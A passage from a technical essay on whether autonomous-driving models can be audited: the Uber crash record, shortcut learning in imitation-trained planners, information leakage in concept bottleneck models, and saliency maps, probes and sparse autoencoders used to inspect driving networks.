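| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
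| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The pedestrian was walking steadily across the road. Each time the software had tracked her long enough to detect her movement, it reclassified her and discarded her tracking history. A time-to-collision (TTC) calculated from its predicted paths would have been infinite until about 1.5 seconds before impact. At that point the car planned to steer around her, but the plan failed 0.3 seconds later, when the software placed her fully in the car's path.

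For a newly classified object in this record, "static" meant that the system had no usable history from which to predict movement. An auditor could easily misread it as a measured speed of zero.

The lost history probably mattered a great deal. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared, and the braking could increase by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. Within those limits, a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs about 42 metres to stop. The car still had nearly 50 metres at 2.5 seconds before impact, so a correct prediction then could have saved her. At 1.2 seconds it had only about 22 metres, which was too little to stop.

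When the software finally recognised the emergency, it did not brake for one second, a delay Uber had built in because it was worried about false alarms. It then planned only a gradual slowdown. Refining the time-to-collision (TTC) formula would not have corrected that design decision.

The named intermediate data let the investigators rule out a reported sensor failure, show that detection had worked, and place the fault between classification and path prediction. They could also connect the fault to design decisions that engineers could change. The software discarded an object's history when it reclassified the object, and its design made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber later changed the software to keep the history. According to Fortune (2019), the company told the NTSB that its new version would have identified the pedestrian and begun controlled braking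 more than 4 seconds before the original impact. This is Uber's account of its own fix, but someone could test it against the recorded data.

The investigators could not have reached these findings from the log alone. They also needed to know how the software used a class to predict a path, which a list of labels doesn't show.

An independent source of measurements might have helped. The Volvo car had its own emergency braking, which was inactive whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, and its braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulated sensors worked ideally, so the real result might have been worse.

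### What the controller does with the numbers

A quantity can be correct and well defined and still mislead the auditor if the controller uses it for something unexpected. This is a particular risk in imitation learning, where a network learns to copy recorded human driving. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) calls the problem "causal confusion" and gives the example of a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that can see the light may learn to brake whenever it is on and ignore the road.

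This looks like success during training. In one minute of driving recorded at ten frames per second, a driver might brake once, for three seconds. A network that repeats the driver's previous action is wrong on only two of the 600 frames, when the braking starts and when it ends, so it is 99.7% accurate. But if that network controls a car that isn't braking, it will keep repeating its own previous action and never brake.

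De Haan and colleagues tested this by adding the previous action to the inputs of controllers for simple simulated tasks and Atari games. The controllers performed worse with this extra information when they had to act for themselves. In one task, driving an underpowered car up a hill, the other inputs were just the car's position and velocity, so clearly named inputs did not prevent the problem. To fix it, the researchers trained one controller that could work with many different subsets of its inputs, then found the right subset by asking an expert or by trying the options out. This method is simpler when each input already stands for one thing. For images, they first had to train another network to separate the picture into factors.

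A car's own speed and acceleration can mislead in the same way as the dashboard light. Suppose a human driver has begun to slow gently for the car ahead, at 1 metre per second squared. A planner that uses no information about the road and simply continues this slowdown will match the driver's path closely for the next few seconds, because the acceleration already reflects the driver's reaction to the car ahead. In a closed-loop test, the planner controls the car, so no human has braked first. The planner receives a speed of 25 metres per second and an acceleration of zero, continues both, and hits the car ahead after 4 seconds.

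*Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* found that a small network without cameras matched the leading planners on an open-loop benchmark. The network used the car's speed, which is about as interpretable as an input can be, and every value was correct. But people wrongly assumed that a planner with a good score must be responding to traffic.

Both findings are several years old, and researchers have since changed the tests and some of the designs. These changes address one known shortcut, but a network can learn others.

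*PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) looked for weaknesses in a planner that receives a list of objects instead of camera images. The planner matched the best systems on several closed-loop benchmarks in the CARLA driving simulator. The researchers then added, removed and moved objects in its input and watched how the planned path changed. Its understanding of some scenes was poor because its training data contained too little variety of obstacles. It had also learned shortcuts from the rigid behavior of the automated expert it copied, and had overfitted to that expert's fixed set of paths. The planner had these flaws despite its named inputs and closed-loop testing.

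### Are faults easier to find when inputs have names?

Supporters of engineered features can respond to all these cases by arguing that every system has faults, and that an engineer can find them sooner when the inputs have names.

The reply is convincing about diagnosis. Anyone can work out by hand which cases TTC misses, because the formula is public and short. *PlanT 2.0* uses an object-level planner because its input is easy to alter. Moving a parked car by 2 metres takes one change to a list, whereas the same edit to camera footage would require a convincing new image for every camera. In Tempe, investigators used the recorded classes and paths to find a rule that Uber could rewrite.

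Named inputs make it easy to test a suspected problem, but they help much less in discovering one. Uber's fleet had driven that test route about 50,000 times before the crash. Any engineer on the project could in principle have read the software's rule for discarding an object's history, but it took a death for the company to learn what the rule could do. The planners that relied on their own speed had a clearly labelled speed input, yet researchers kept comparing them by their open-loop scores until someone tried leaving out the cameras. An auditor should therefore alter each named input, including those that look harmless, instead of waiting for an odd result.

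The speed shortcut also shows how much this advantage depends on the network's design. Researchers could expose the shortcut in a camera-based network because the car's speed was a separate input they could change. A network that receives several successive frames can estimate speed from the scene's motion, with or without a speed input. An auditor who suspects the same shortcut in such a network has to edit the video or look inside the network.

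## Whether concept bottleneck models decide by the concepts they name

Engineers build concept bottleneck models to spare the auditor both of these tasks. Such a model first predicts values for a list of concepts that people have named, such as "vehicle ahead" or "road wet", and then decides from those values alone. PARA-Drive's planner, by contrast, does not use the objects its network displays. In principle, an auditor who reads a bottleneck model's concept values knows everything the decision is based on.

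### How the model works

The design became popular through Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. It has two stages. The first, g, turns an image x into one score per concept, and the second, f, turns the scores into a decision:

decision = f(g(x))

In the braking example, g might output 0.95 for "vehicle ahead", 0.90 for "closing fast" and 0.10 for "road wet", and f would turn these three numbers into a braking command. For training, every image needs the correct decision y and a human label c for each concept. The training process can then reduce two kinds of error, one in the decision and one in the concepts:

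total loss = L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ × Σ L_C(g_j(x), c_j)

L_Y measures how wrong the decision is, L_C measures how wrong each concept score is, and λ sets how much the concepts count. Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the two stages:

- Independent training fits g to the human labels and fits f to those same labels. The second stage receives g's own scores only when the finished model is in use.
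- Sequential training fits g first, then fits f to the scores that g produces.
- Joint training fits both stages at once to the total loss, so errors in the final decision also change the concept scores.

A person can correct a concept score while the model is in use. If glare makes g output 0.10 for "vehicle ahead", someone who sees the vehicle can change the score to 1, and f then recalculates the decision. This would be impractical in a moving car, but an engineer could do it with a recorded image to find out whether the missed vehicle explains the missed braking. The test shows how the model's decision depends on the score, but not what causes accidents.

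Koh and colleagues tried concept bottleneck models on two image tasks. One was grading arthritis from 0 to 3 in 36,369 knee x-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs. The other was identifying 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs, using 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour.

| Training | Typical x-ray grading error | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
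| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network without concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Concepts on a side branch | 0.425 | 16.2% |

The bottleneck did not hurt performance on the x-rays, but it lowered accuracy on the birds by a few percentage points. The network in the last row did best on the birds, but correcting its concepts does not change its answer.

On the x-rays, supplying the true values of just two concepts cut the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten supplied, independent training gave the best results. But with λ lowered to 0.01, the joint model got slightly worse when given the true concepts, although it should have improved if its second stage depended only on the concepts' meanings.

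### How a score can carry a second fact

Suppose a braking model has the concept "vehicle ahead" but no concept for brake lights. Two scenes occur equally often. Both have a vehicle ahead, but the car should brake only in the one where that vehicle's brake lights are on. The first stage scores "vehicle ahead" at 0.81 when the lights are on and 0.79 when they are off. The second stage brakes if the score is above 0.80.

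The car brakes for brake lights, but both scores mean yes, so a log would show "vehicle ahead: yes" in both scenes and an auditor would conclude that the car brakes for vehicles. Researchers call this *leakage* because information other than the named concept affects the decision through the concept's score.

Training barely penalizes a signal hidden in the concept scores. A common concept loss is −ln(score) when the true answer is yes. Scores of 0.81 and 0.79 give an average loss of 0.22322, and scoring both scenes at 0.80 gives 0.22314, so the hidden signal adds 0.00008. Without the signal, the second stage can predict whether to brake no better than chance, for a loss of ln 2, or 0.69. A steep enough second stage can use the signal to reduce that loss almost to zero. The signal would therefore lower the joint training loss unless λ, the weight on the concept loss, were close to 9,000 or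 higher. A smaller split, such as 0.801 and 0.799, would add about a hundredth as much concept loss.

Leakage also makes corrections unreliable. If a person changes the score from 0.79 to 1 to confirm that a vehicle is present, the score passes 0.80 and the car brakes, even though the original "yes" was right and the vehicle's brake lights are off.

### Evidence that trained models leak

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) tested for leakage on the x-ray task by training models with only one concept each. Without leakage, such a model should do about as well as a predictor that receives only the concept's true value. For the tenth concept, the predictor had an error of 0.80. The jointly trained model with only that concept had an error of 0.44, almost as low as the jointly trained model with all ten (0.42). The jointly trained single-concept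 models had lower errors than the true-value predictors for all ten concepts.

Sequential training seemed much safer. It also beat the true value on nine of the ten concepts, but by at most 0.09. Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that the sequential models did about as well as the true concepts, and that independent training might be the only method that makes the models work as intended.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found leakage under sequential training too. They took images of handwritten digits, removed every 4 and 5, and trained a first stage to predict two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The true answer was always no, so the concepts could not help distinguish odd digits from even ones. Yet a second stage trained on the two scores distinguished them with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The first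 stage was not trained to tell odd from even. Its scores leaked information because a probability reflects how closely an image resembles a 4, which differs between a 9 and a 0.

Leaving a needed concept off the list makes leakage worse. In another of their experiments, the correct answer was yes if at least two of three independent quantities were positive, but a jointly trained model had only two of the three concepts. The true values of those two concepts determine the answer when they agree, which is half the time. When they disagree, yes and no are equally likely. A model using only those values could therefore reach an AUC, the chance of ranking a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, of at most 0.875, but this model reached 0.999. Adding an unnamed third score to absorb the missing concept did not prevent leakage into the named scores, and the extra score did not reliably match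 the missing concept.

*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) measured how leakage affects the concepts themselves. Its "soft" models pass probabilities to the second stage, while "hard" models pass only yes or no. The table gives the results on the bird photographs. In the middle column, a bird counts as correct only if the model gets all 112 attributes right.

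| Model | All concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 1 | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Soft, independent | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, with linked concepts | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The first row uses the same λ as Koh and colleagues' bird model. That model got about 97% of individual attributes right, which leaves three or four errors per bird. The soft joint models could still name the species because their scores contained information beyond the attributes. Supplying true concept values quickly reduced these models' accuracy but improved that of the hard models. High accuracy on the final decision is therefore poor evidence that a model used its concepts, and even high average accuracy on the concepts is not conclusive.

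### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to round each score to yes or no, so that 0.81 and 0.79 both become "yes". The hard models of Havasi and colleagues similarly use yes-or-no answers, but they treat the scores as probabilities, draw many lists of answers, and average the resulting decisions. A score of 0.81 gives a "yes" in about 81 lists out of 100 and a score of 0.79 in about 79, so the difference can move the final probability by only about two percentage points. The second stage also trains on human labels rather than the scores, so it cannot learn a code hidden in them.

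Plain hard models lost some accuracy, scoring 79.5% on species in the table, against 82.7% for the best soft model in the study. Predicting the concepts one after another, with each prediction taking the earlier ones into account, recovered most of this loss. Once a model has predicted "fur", for example, it can give "scales" a low probability. This version, shown in the table's last row, was also the most accurate on hospital records, where the task was to calculate a warning score for patients (48.5% right, against 48.0% for the best soft models).

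The linked model needed more computing time. Based on the reported timings, training on the bird data took roughly 53 minutes for a soft model and 4.6 hours for the linked one. On the hospital data, each pass through the training set took the linked model about seven times as long. The linked model also averages 200 sampled lists for every prediction, and the added delay matters more when driving a car than when identifying birds.

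Rounding does not fully solve the problem. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no features can capture a surprising amount of information about an image. Ten such values can distinguish 1,024 kinds of scene, so a jointly trained network could in principle encode information about the image in wrong answers.

If the concept list is incomplete, blocking leakage makes the decisions worse. Havasi and colleagues therefore add a side channel, an openly separate set of unnamed values that carries what the concepts miss. They measure the need for it with a completeness score:

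C = I(y; c) ÷ I(y; c, x)

I(y; c) is how much information the concepts give about the correct answer, and I(y; c, x) is how much the concepts and the image give together. In the experiment with three quantities, two concepts determine the answer in half of the cases, so C would be 0.5. With the third concept, it would be 1. On both of the researchers' datasets, the side channel closed the accuracy gap with the soft models, and corrections still worked. An operator can switch off the side channel when the decision must rest on named concepts alone.

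Koh and colleagues warned that a side channel could duplicate the concepts, making it impossible to change one concept in isolation. For an auditor, though, a labelled side channel is better than leakage, because the auditor can see how much of the decision depends on something other than the named concepts.

Another approach is to penalise each concept score during training for containing information beyond its own concept. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) proposes this and argues that the usual losses never create a real bottleneck, because they push each score to contain its concept but do not stop it from containing anything else.

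The newest proposal trains the link between concepts and decisions directly. Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, start from the complaint that a concept can light up alongside a decision without causing it. They give each concept a short list of numbers, a vector, whose length shows whether the concept is present. Their training then adds penalties for breaking three rules:

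- Swapping an absent concept's vector for a "present" one should not change the output.
- The separate contributions of the concepts that are present should add up to the expert's action.
- The contributions of all the concepts should add up to the model's total output, with no hidden interaction between them.

These rules make it much easier to measure each concept's contribution. But the first may make corrections less effective, because it trains the second stage to keep its output steady when an absent concept appears. A vector also has a direction, which Rountree and colleagues deliberately leave free to encode how a concept is expressed. In their driving test, a simulated car must steer, accelerate and brake by continuous amounts, and its concepts are "left", "right" and "straight", with exactly one present at a time. If the car's actions depended only on which concept was present,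 it could take only three different actions. Any finer variation has to come from the vector's direction, so an auditor may learn that "left" caused the steering without learning why the car steered so sharply.

### Measuring leakage

An auditor can estimate leakage by comparing a model's concept scores with the true concept values. If the scores predict the correct decision better than the true values do, they must contain information that the true values lack. The 2025 paper *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* makes this comparison with two simple classifiers, one given the true values and the other the model's scores. It repeats the comparison with growing numbers of concepts and combines the gaps in performance into a measure called LEAK, which is 0 if the scores never have an advantage and close to 1 if they leak heavily.

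*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) estimates the surplus in terms of information. The measure tracked leakage well in artificial data where the researchers controlled the amount of leakage. The estimate depended on the classifier used, so two auditors could get different figures for the same model. The researchers left applying the measure to real-world datasets for later work.

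*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports two such figures for four designs. Concept-task leakage is how much more information a concept's score carries about the decision than the concept's true value does. Interconcept leakage is how much more information two concepts' scores carry about each other than their true values do. Concept-task leakage was 0.052 for an ordinary bottleneck, 0.098 for a design that represents each concept by a vector, and 0.108 for one that represents each concept by a probability distribution. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the order of the last two could easily change.

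The fourth design, ECBM, scored 0.002 on the first leakage measure and zero on the second. It scored this low because it predicts the decision from the image and not from its concepts. A low leakage score is therefore little evidence that a model decides by its concepts unless the auditor has also changed a concept and seen the decision change.

*LICORICE* (2024) applies that second test to agents trained by trial and error in simple simulated tasks. Randomly changing a fifth of the concept values in three of the tasks lowered the agents' rewards, and the rewards recovered as more values were corrected. In one case, changing a door's concept value from "open" to "closed" changed what the agent did. This is good evidence that the concepts affect the decision, but it can't rule out leakage, because altering a score that carries a second fact also changes the decision.

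*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defends some leakage. This is reasonable in driving, since the car in the worked example would drive worse if the brake lights could not influence it. But its log would mislead someone investigating a crash, and the engineers could have got the same driving with an accurate log by adding "brake lights on" to the list of concepts.

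### Concepts that a language model supplies

Labelling every image by hand is expensive, so many developers now automate it. A language model writes the list of concepts, and a vision-language model, trained to match images with text, scores how well each phrase fits each image. This process doesn't require anyone to look at individual images, so developers may not have checked whether each score measures the concept it is named after.

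*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tested a well-known model of this type for leakage, where concept scores carry information beyond the concepts they name. One test shuffles the concept labels among the training images, so the labels are unrelated to the image or the right answer. If a model retrained on them still predicts well, it must be getting its information some other way. Another test compares a model's accuracy when it predicts from its own concept scores with its accuracy when it predicts from the true concepts. The automatically labelled model leaked strongly, because its second stage got the answer from the exact values of the scores. The paper's own model, trained with human labels, showed no sign of leakage.

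*Towards Safer and Understandable Driver Intention Prediction* (Karuppasamy, Gangisetty and colleagues, 2025) notes that language-based methods for video have trouble with position and direction. This matters in driving because a car 40 metres ahead in the same lane and one equally far ahead in the next lane may match the same phrase about equally well, but only the first is a reason to brake.

### A concept bottleneck for driving

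The best-known driving example, *Driving through the Concept Gridlock* (Echterhoff, Yan and colleagues, 2023), uses 643 short descriptions of traffic scenes as its concepts, such as "a car in the lane ahead in close proximity". Some came from the language model GPT-3.5 and the rest from human descriptions in nuScenes, a collection of recorded city driving. The vision-language model CLIP scored every frame against every description, and a Longformer network used the sequence of scores to predict the steering angle and the distance to the vehicle ahead. The intended applications were cruise control and lane keeping, but the model only predicts recorded driving and never controls a car.

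They used part of Comma2k19, a set of mostly motorway recordings from the San Francisco Bay Area, and 250 nuScenes scenes of 20 seconds each. They left out gaps of more than 70 metres. The table compares errors for the concepts with errors for several learned representations.

| Visual input | Values per frame | Comma gap error | Comma steering error | nuScenes gap error | nuScenes steering error |
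|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet with GapFormer, an earlier system | 512 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| ResNet | 512 | 3.79 | 0.03 | 26.5 | 5.87 |
| Vision transformer | 768 | 5.23 | 0.06 | 1.31 | 3.75 |
| CLIP image features | 512 | 7.95 | 0.03 | 5.46 | 0.57 |
| All 643 concepts | 643 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 4.21 | 1.89 |
| 100 concepts chosen at random | 100 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

Echterhoff and colleagues call the concept model competitive. That is fair for predicting the gap to the vehicle ahead on motorways, but its steering error there was more than eight times that of any learned representation. The random selection of 100 concepts did much better than the full list of 643, perhaps because many of those are near-duplicates, as the researchers suggest.

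Crowdworkers checked the explanations by watching short videos shown with the model's top three concepts. By majority vote, at least one of the three was correct in 94% of the nuScenes videos and 90% of the Comma ones, but this is a lenient standard. In individual answers, all three were correct only 23% of the time for nuScenes and 19% for Comma. In a separate comparison, the top three concepts shared words with the human scene description in 81% of nuScenes scenes.

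Both checks test whether the concepts describe the scene, not whether they caused the prediction. The researchers did not change any concept to see whether the prediction would change. They also interpreted the Longformer's attention, which rose, for example, as the car passed a trailer. Attention may show when something in the scene mattered to the network, but it doesn't show which concept mattered.

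There are strong reasons to doubt that the concepts explain the predictions. The Longformer also receives the car's earlier speeds, steering angles and gaps, which bypass the concepts. The motorway recordings have four samples a second, so a gap that closes at 1 metre per second changes by only 25 centimetres between samples. Repeating the last gap would therefore be very accurate. In one nuScenes test, a model with 48 random concepts had a gap error of 0.02. If that figure is in metres, the error is 2 centimetres, and 48 phrases about traffic could hardly provide enough information for such precision. The model almost certainly predicted the gap mainly from earlier gaps.

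The full concept list isn't a bottleneck in the ordinary sense either. CLIP represents an image with 512 numbers, and each of the 643 concept scores is a weighted sum of those numbers, apart from a scaling factor. If the concept phrases are varied enough, anyone could use the scores to solve for the 512 numbers almost exactly, and so recover even the information that no phrase mentions. The scores also can't contain anything that CLIP's numbers lack, so the concept model's lower gap error on both datasets must come from easier training, not better information.

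For the same reason, the study's comparison of concept sources is hard to interpret. The gap error with descriptions from GPT-3.5 was about half that with human ones (0.89 against 1.77 on the motorway recordings). The GPT-3.5 descriptions may be better concepts, or they may just carry more information that they don't name.

Karuppasamy and colleagues built a more recent concept bottleneck model for driving, using human labels. It uses views of the road and the driver's gaze to predict which of seven manoeuvres a human driver is about to make. Its 17 concepts are explanations such as "ego-vehicle is nearing the intersection". The second stage predicts the manoeuvre from a simple weighted sum of these concepts, so an auditor can read it directly. Annotators labelled 1,568 clips and settled doubtful cases by a vote among ten people.

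But both stages were trained jointly and with continuous scores, the combination that leaked most in the x-ray and bird experiments. Some explanations are also very rare. "Nearing an intersection and traffic light is green" accompanies a right turn only twice in the dataset, too few times to learn or test how the concept affects that prediction. Others, such as "a left turn coming ahead", are so close to the manoeuvre that they explain little.

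### When the concepts are the reason

The concepts can be the reason for a decision only if nothing else reaches the second stage. An engineer can check this by holding every concept value fixed, varying all the other inputs, and seeing whether the decision changes. The Gridlock model would probably fail this test because of its gap history. GM's path generator would probably fail too if its embeddings affect the path.

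The values must also be no more precise than their names justify. This applies even to models with no side path, such as the planner CW-Net. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (2024) calls CW-Net causally faithful because it scores paths solely from concept probabilities. Physical quantities have the same weakness if a network estimates them. A gap reported as 40.2 metres with brake lights on and 39.8 with them off would reveal the state of the lights just as well as 0.81 and 0.79. Rounding to the nearest metre would remove that information. Calculating the gap by formula from measured positions, as SCoBots do with their relations, would also remove it, provided that the positions don't encode it themselves.

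An auditor can test for hidden facts without concept labels by collecting recorded scenes with identical rounded concept values and checking whether the decisions differ. In the worked example, both scenes have the entry "vehicle ahead: yes", but the car brakes in only one.

The second stage has to be simple enough to read or to test on every combination of concepts. Twenty yes-or-no concepts give about a million combinations, which can all be tested, but the 112 bird attributes give about 5 × 10³³, which is far too many.

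Even then, the explanation does not show what the concept score was based on. Margeloiu and colleagues mapped which parts of a photograph influenced the "wing pattern" score and found that the whole bird did, although they suspect that such maps may not suit these models. A "vehicle ahead" score could similarly depend on a shadow or the type of road. Koh and colleagues found that concept bottlenecks gave some protection against such irrelevant cues when the backgrounds behind the birds changed between training and testing. The joint bottleneck misidentified 48% of the birds, compared with 63% for the ordinary network, but its error rate was still more than twice as high as usual.

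A model that meets all these conditions still has the weakness of any fixed list. Without a concept for brake lights, the car in the worked example can't distinguish its two scenes. Its engineers could add the concept once testing revealed the mistake, but they would need new labels and have to retrain at least part of the model.

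## Whether the inside of an end-to-end driving model can be read after training

Engineers can choose a model's concepts before training, as in a concept bottleneck, or let a network learn whatever helps it drive and work out afterwards what its internal numbers mean. Kendall's claim that good tools now exist for interpreting a trained network is important to the case for learned representations. If it is right, a carmaker could keep learned cues such as a pedestrian's gaze and still give an auditor something to read.

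The oldest tools mark the parts of a camera image that influence a network's output. Newer tools search the network's activations for a known quantity, or break the activations down into features that a researcher can name and switch off.

### Saliency and attention maps

A saliency map colours each pixel by its influence on the output. The simplest kind measures how much the output changes when one pixel changes slightly:

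influence of pixel i = |∂(output) ÷ ∂(pixel i)|

An attention map displays weights that many networks already compute. Such a network gives each part of its input a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and passes the weighted sum to the next layer.

Researchers were examining trained driving networks by 2017, according to the review of earlier work in *Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026). Bojarski and colleagues highlighted the pixels that influenced a network's steering. Kim and Canny mapped a network's attention, then removed the highlighted regions to find out which ones actually affected the steering.

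That second step was necessary because a sensible-looking map can be wrong about the cause, as the Pong agents' maps were. Suppose a network brakes fully whenever its signals for "car ahead" and "brake lights" add up to 1 or more. If both signals are at 1, a slight change in either leaves the total well above 1 and the braking unchanged. The map would then leave both regions blank, although together they are the only reason for braking.

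In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) used a more general test: they replaced a trained network's parameters with random ones, which erases what it learned. A map that explains the network's learning should then change completely, but some popular methods produced much the same map as before, mostly tracing the outlines of objects in the image.

Motzkus and Bernhard also note that a heatmap can't easily display a response to lighting or weather, which affects the whole image, or to the car's own speed, which isn't in the image. In one planner they studied, the network's structure produced strong colouring in the centre of the image that could hide the real signal.

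Attention weights have a different weakness, which is that a region's contribution to the sum depends on its value as well as its weight. A region with a weight of 0.6 and a value of 0.1 contributes 0.06, while one with a weight of 0.2 and a value of 2 contributes 0.4. *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (2026) compares a simulated driving agent's attention with a risk score based on time to collision, which is zero when a collision is 3 seconds or more away. Even a perfect match would show only that attention rises with the risk score.

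### Probing for speed, distance and TTC

A linear probe tests whether a particular quantity is present in a network's internal numbers. A researcher records these numbers, h₁, h₂ and so on, for thousands of scenes in which the true value is known, then fits a weighted sum:

estimate = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

A probe estimates a quantity from a layer's activations without changing the network. If the estimate is accurate on new scenes, the layer contains information about the quantity in an easily accessible form. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) credits the method to Alain and Bengio (2016).

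A network could contain the TTC without containing the gap or the closing speed, because the TTC can also be found by dividing the angle the car ahead fills by the rate at which that angle grows. In the running example, a car 2 metres wide and 40 metres away fills an angle of 0.05 radians. As the gap closes at 10 metres per second, this angle grows by 0.0125 radians per second, and 0.05 ÷ 0.0125 gives 4 seconds. *Investigating Spatiotemporal Redundancy in Video Transformer for Collision Anticipation* (2026) probes for this kind of expansion, but in a network that anticipates collisions from video and doesn't drive. No published study appears to have probed a driving controller for TTC itself.

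The closest work, *Speed in the Blind Spot* (Winter, Englmeier and Flohr, 2026), tested whether a car's own speed could be read from the internal numbers of vision-language models shown recorded city driving. Most were general-purpose models, but one, Alpamayo-1.5, was built for driving. In three of the general models, probes of these numbers estimated the speed with an average error of 4.7 to 5.8 km/h, compared with 10.5 km/h for always guessing the median speed. When the same models were asked for the speed in words, the error was 10.2 to 16.8 km/h. An auditor who questions a model in plain language may therefore get a less accurate answer than its internal numbers could provide.

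An error of 5 km/h is still large for this purpose. Even if every other value were exact, the TTC in the running example could be anywhere from 3.5 to 4.6 seconds.

The speed of other vehicles was much harder to find. Probes classified a marked vehicle as "stopped", "slow" or "moderate". With five frames of video, they scored between 29% and 50% on six general models and 61% on Alpamayo-1.5. Random guessing scores 33%. Without the other car's speed, an auditor can't calculate a closing speed or a TTC.

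The test also left out the part of Alpamayo-1.5 that generates the car's path, so it couldn't establish whether the driving depends on these speeds. A successful probe doesn't show how a network arrived at a value either. In one general model, shuffling the earlier video frames reduced the probe's score for the car's own speed only from 77.3% to 76.5%. The score should have dropped more if the model measured motion from frame to frame, so the model may have relied partly on the type of street.

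*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing whether a network uses the information that probes find in it. The networks in this study receive lists of road users and map data instead of camera images. The probes predicted which of 64 squares, each 12.5 metres wide, a nearby vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. Because the input already contains information about the vehicle's future position, the researchers compared each result with that of a probe fitted directly to the input.

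The signal for the area close to the car became clearly stronger only in the last second before simulated collisions, which is very late to start braking. In the running example, steady braking of 1.25 metres per second squared is enough at a TTC of 4 seconds, but at a TTC of 1 second the car needs 5 metres per second squared.

The researchers then altered the internal numbers for another vehicle so that its predicted position changed, and checked whether the car's own plan changed too. The plan changed in 113 of 181 cases across three networks. This is causal evidence, which a probe alone can't provide, that predictions about other vehicles affect the plan. But the researchers read the new plan with another probe instead of letting the car drive it, so the result doesn't show that a collision would have been avoided.

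*Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (Zhang, Leng and colleagues, 2026) studied three planners that turn random noise into a path over several steps. For two of them, probes predicted each path's final PDM score, which includes a time-to-collision (TTC) check, from the planner's internal numbers after the first step. Using these predictions to choose among 16 unfinished paths raised the average score by 1.03 points out of 100 for one planner and 0.50 for the other.

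The gain is useful because the planner only has to finish the chosen path, but it is weak evidence of what the planners compute. When Zhang and colleagues took pairs of paths from the first planner, the probe identified the better one 48.7% of the time, slightly worse than chance. The probe can still improve the average by avoiding a few very bad paths. Zhang and colleagues state that a readable score doesn't mean the planner itself estimates or uses it.

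### How a sparse autoencoder works

A probe finds only what the researcher thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no list of quantities. It is a second network, trained on the internal numbers that the first one produces at a chosen layer:

z = TopK(E(x))

x̂ = D × z

loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

Here x is the list of internal numbers. The encoder, E, turns x into one score per feature. The top-k rule keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero, so only a few features are active at once. The decoder, D, has a direction for each feature, and each direction is a fixed pattern across the internal numbers. D multiplies each direction by that feature's score and adds the results to give x̂, a reconstruction of x. Training adjusts E and D to minimize the loss, which is the squared difference between x and x̂.

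Take a layer with only two internal numbers and an SAE with three features, whose directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). A camera image produces the numbers 3 and 4.5. Suppose the encoder scores each feature by multiplying these by the feature's direction and adding up:

- The first feature scores 3.
- The second scores 4.5.
- The third scores 3 × 0.6 + 4.5 × 0.8 = 5.4.

If k is 1, only the third feature is kept. The decoder returns 5.4 × (0.6, 0.8), or (3.24, 4.32), and the loss is 0.24² + 0.18² = 0.09. The third feature draws on both internal numbers, so nobody could recognise it from either one alone. Researchers think networks often overlap concepts like this to store more of them than they have numbers.

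A researcher has to name each SAE feature by collecting the images that score highest for it and looking for what they have in common. If they all show a car close ahead, the researcher might call the feature "car ahead". That name is a guess, because the same images might also all show junctions.

The researcher can then intervene by setting the score of 5.4 to zero, which switches the feature off, or doubling it, which amplifies the feature. The decoder turns the altered scores back into internal numbers, the rest of the driving network runs as usual, and the researcher checks whether the planned path changes. This can show that the feature influences the path, which a map or a probe can't show alone.

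### Switching off three features

Motzkus and Bernhard applied sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to GTRS and iPAD, two planners that score candidate paths. GTRS has a separate output for each criterion in the PDM score, including time to collision, collisions and traffic lights. Their main SAE for GTRS is placed just before these outputs and has 256 features, with 64 active at a time.

The reconstruction reproduced 99.5% of the variation in the planner's internal numbers, but inserting it into the planner lowered the driving score from 0.524 to 0.496. The missing 0.5% evidently affected the driving, so an auditor who works with the reconstruction is examining a slightly different and worse planner.

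The features still revealed things that the outputs did not. In one scene, a feature for yellow road markings at left turns was strongly active but counted against the chosen path, which went straight on. A log of active features would have listed the markings without showing that they favoured a different manoeuvre. In iPAD, removing the rear camera's image left every feature unchanged. The planner apparently did not use that camera, which an engineer would want to know before allowing the planner to change lanes.

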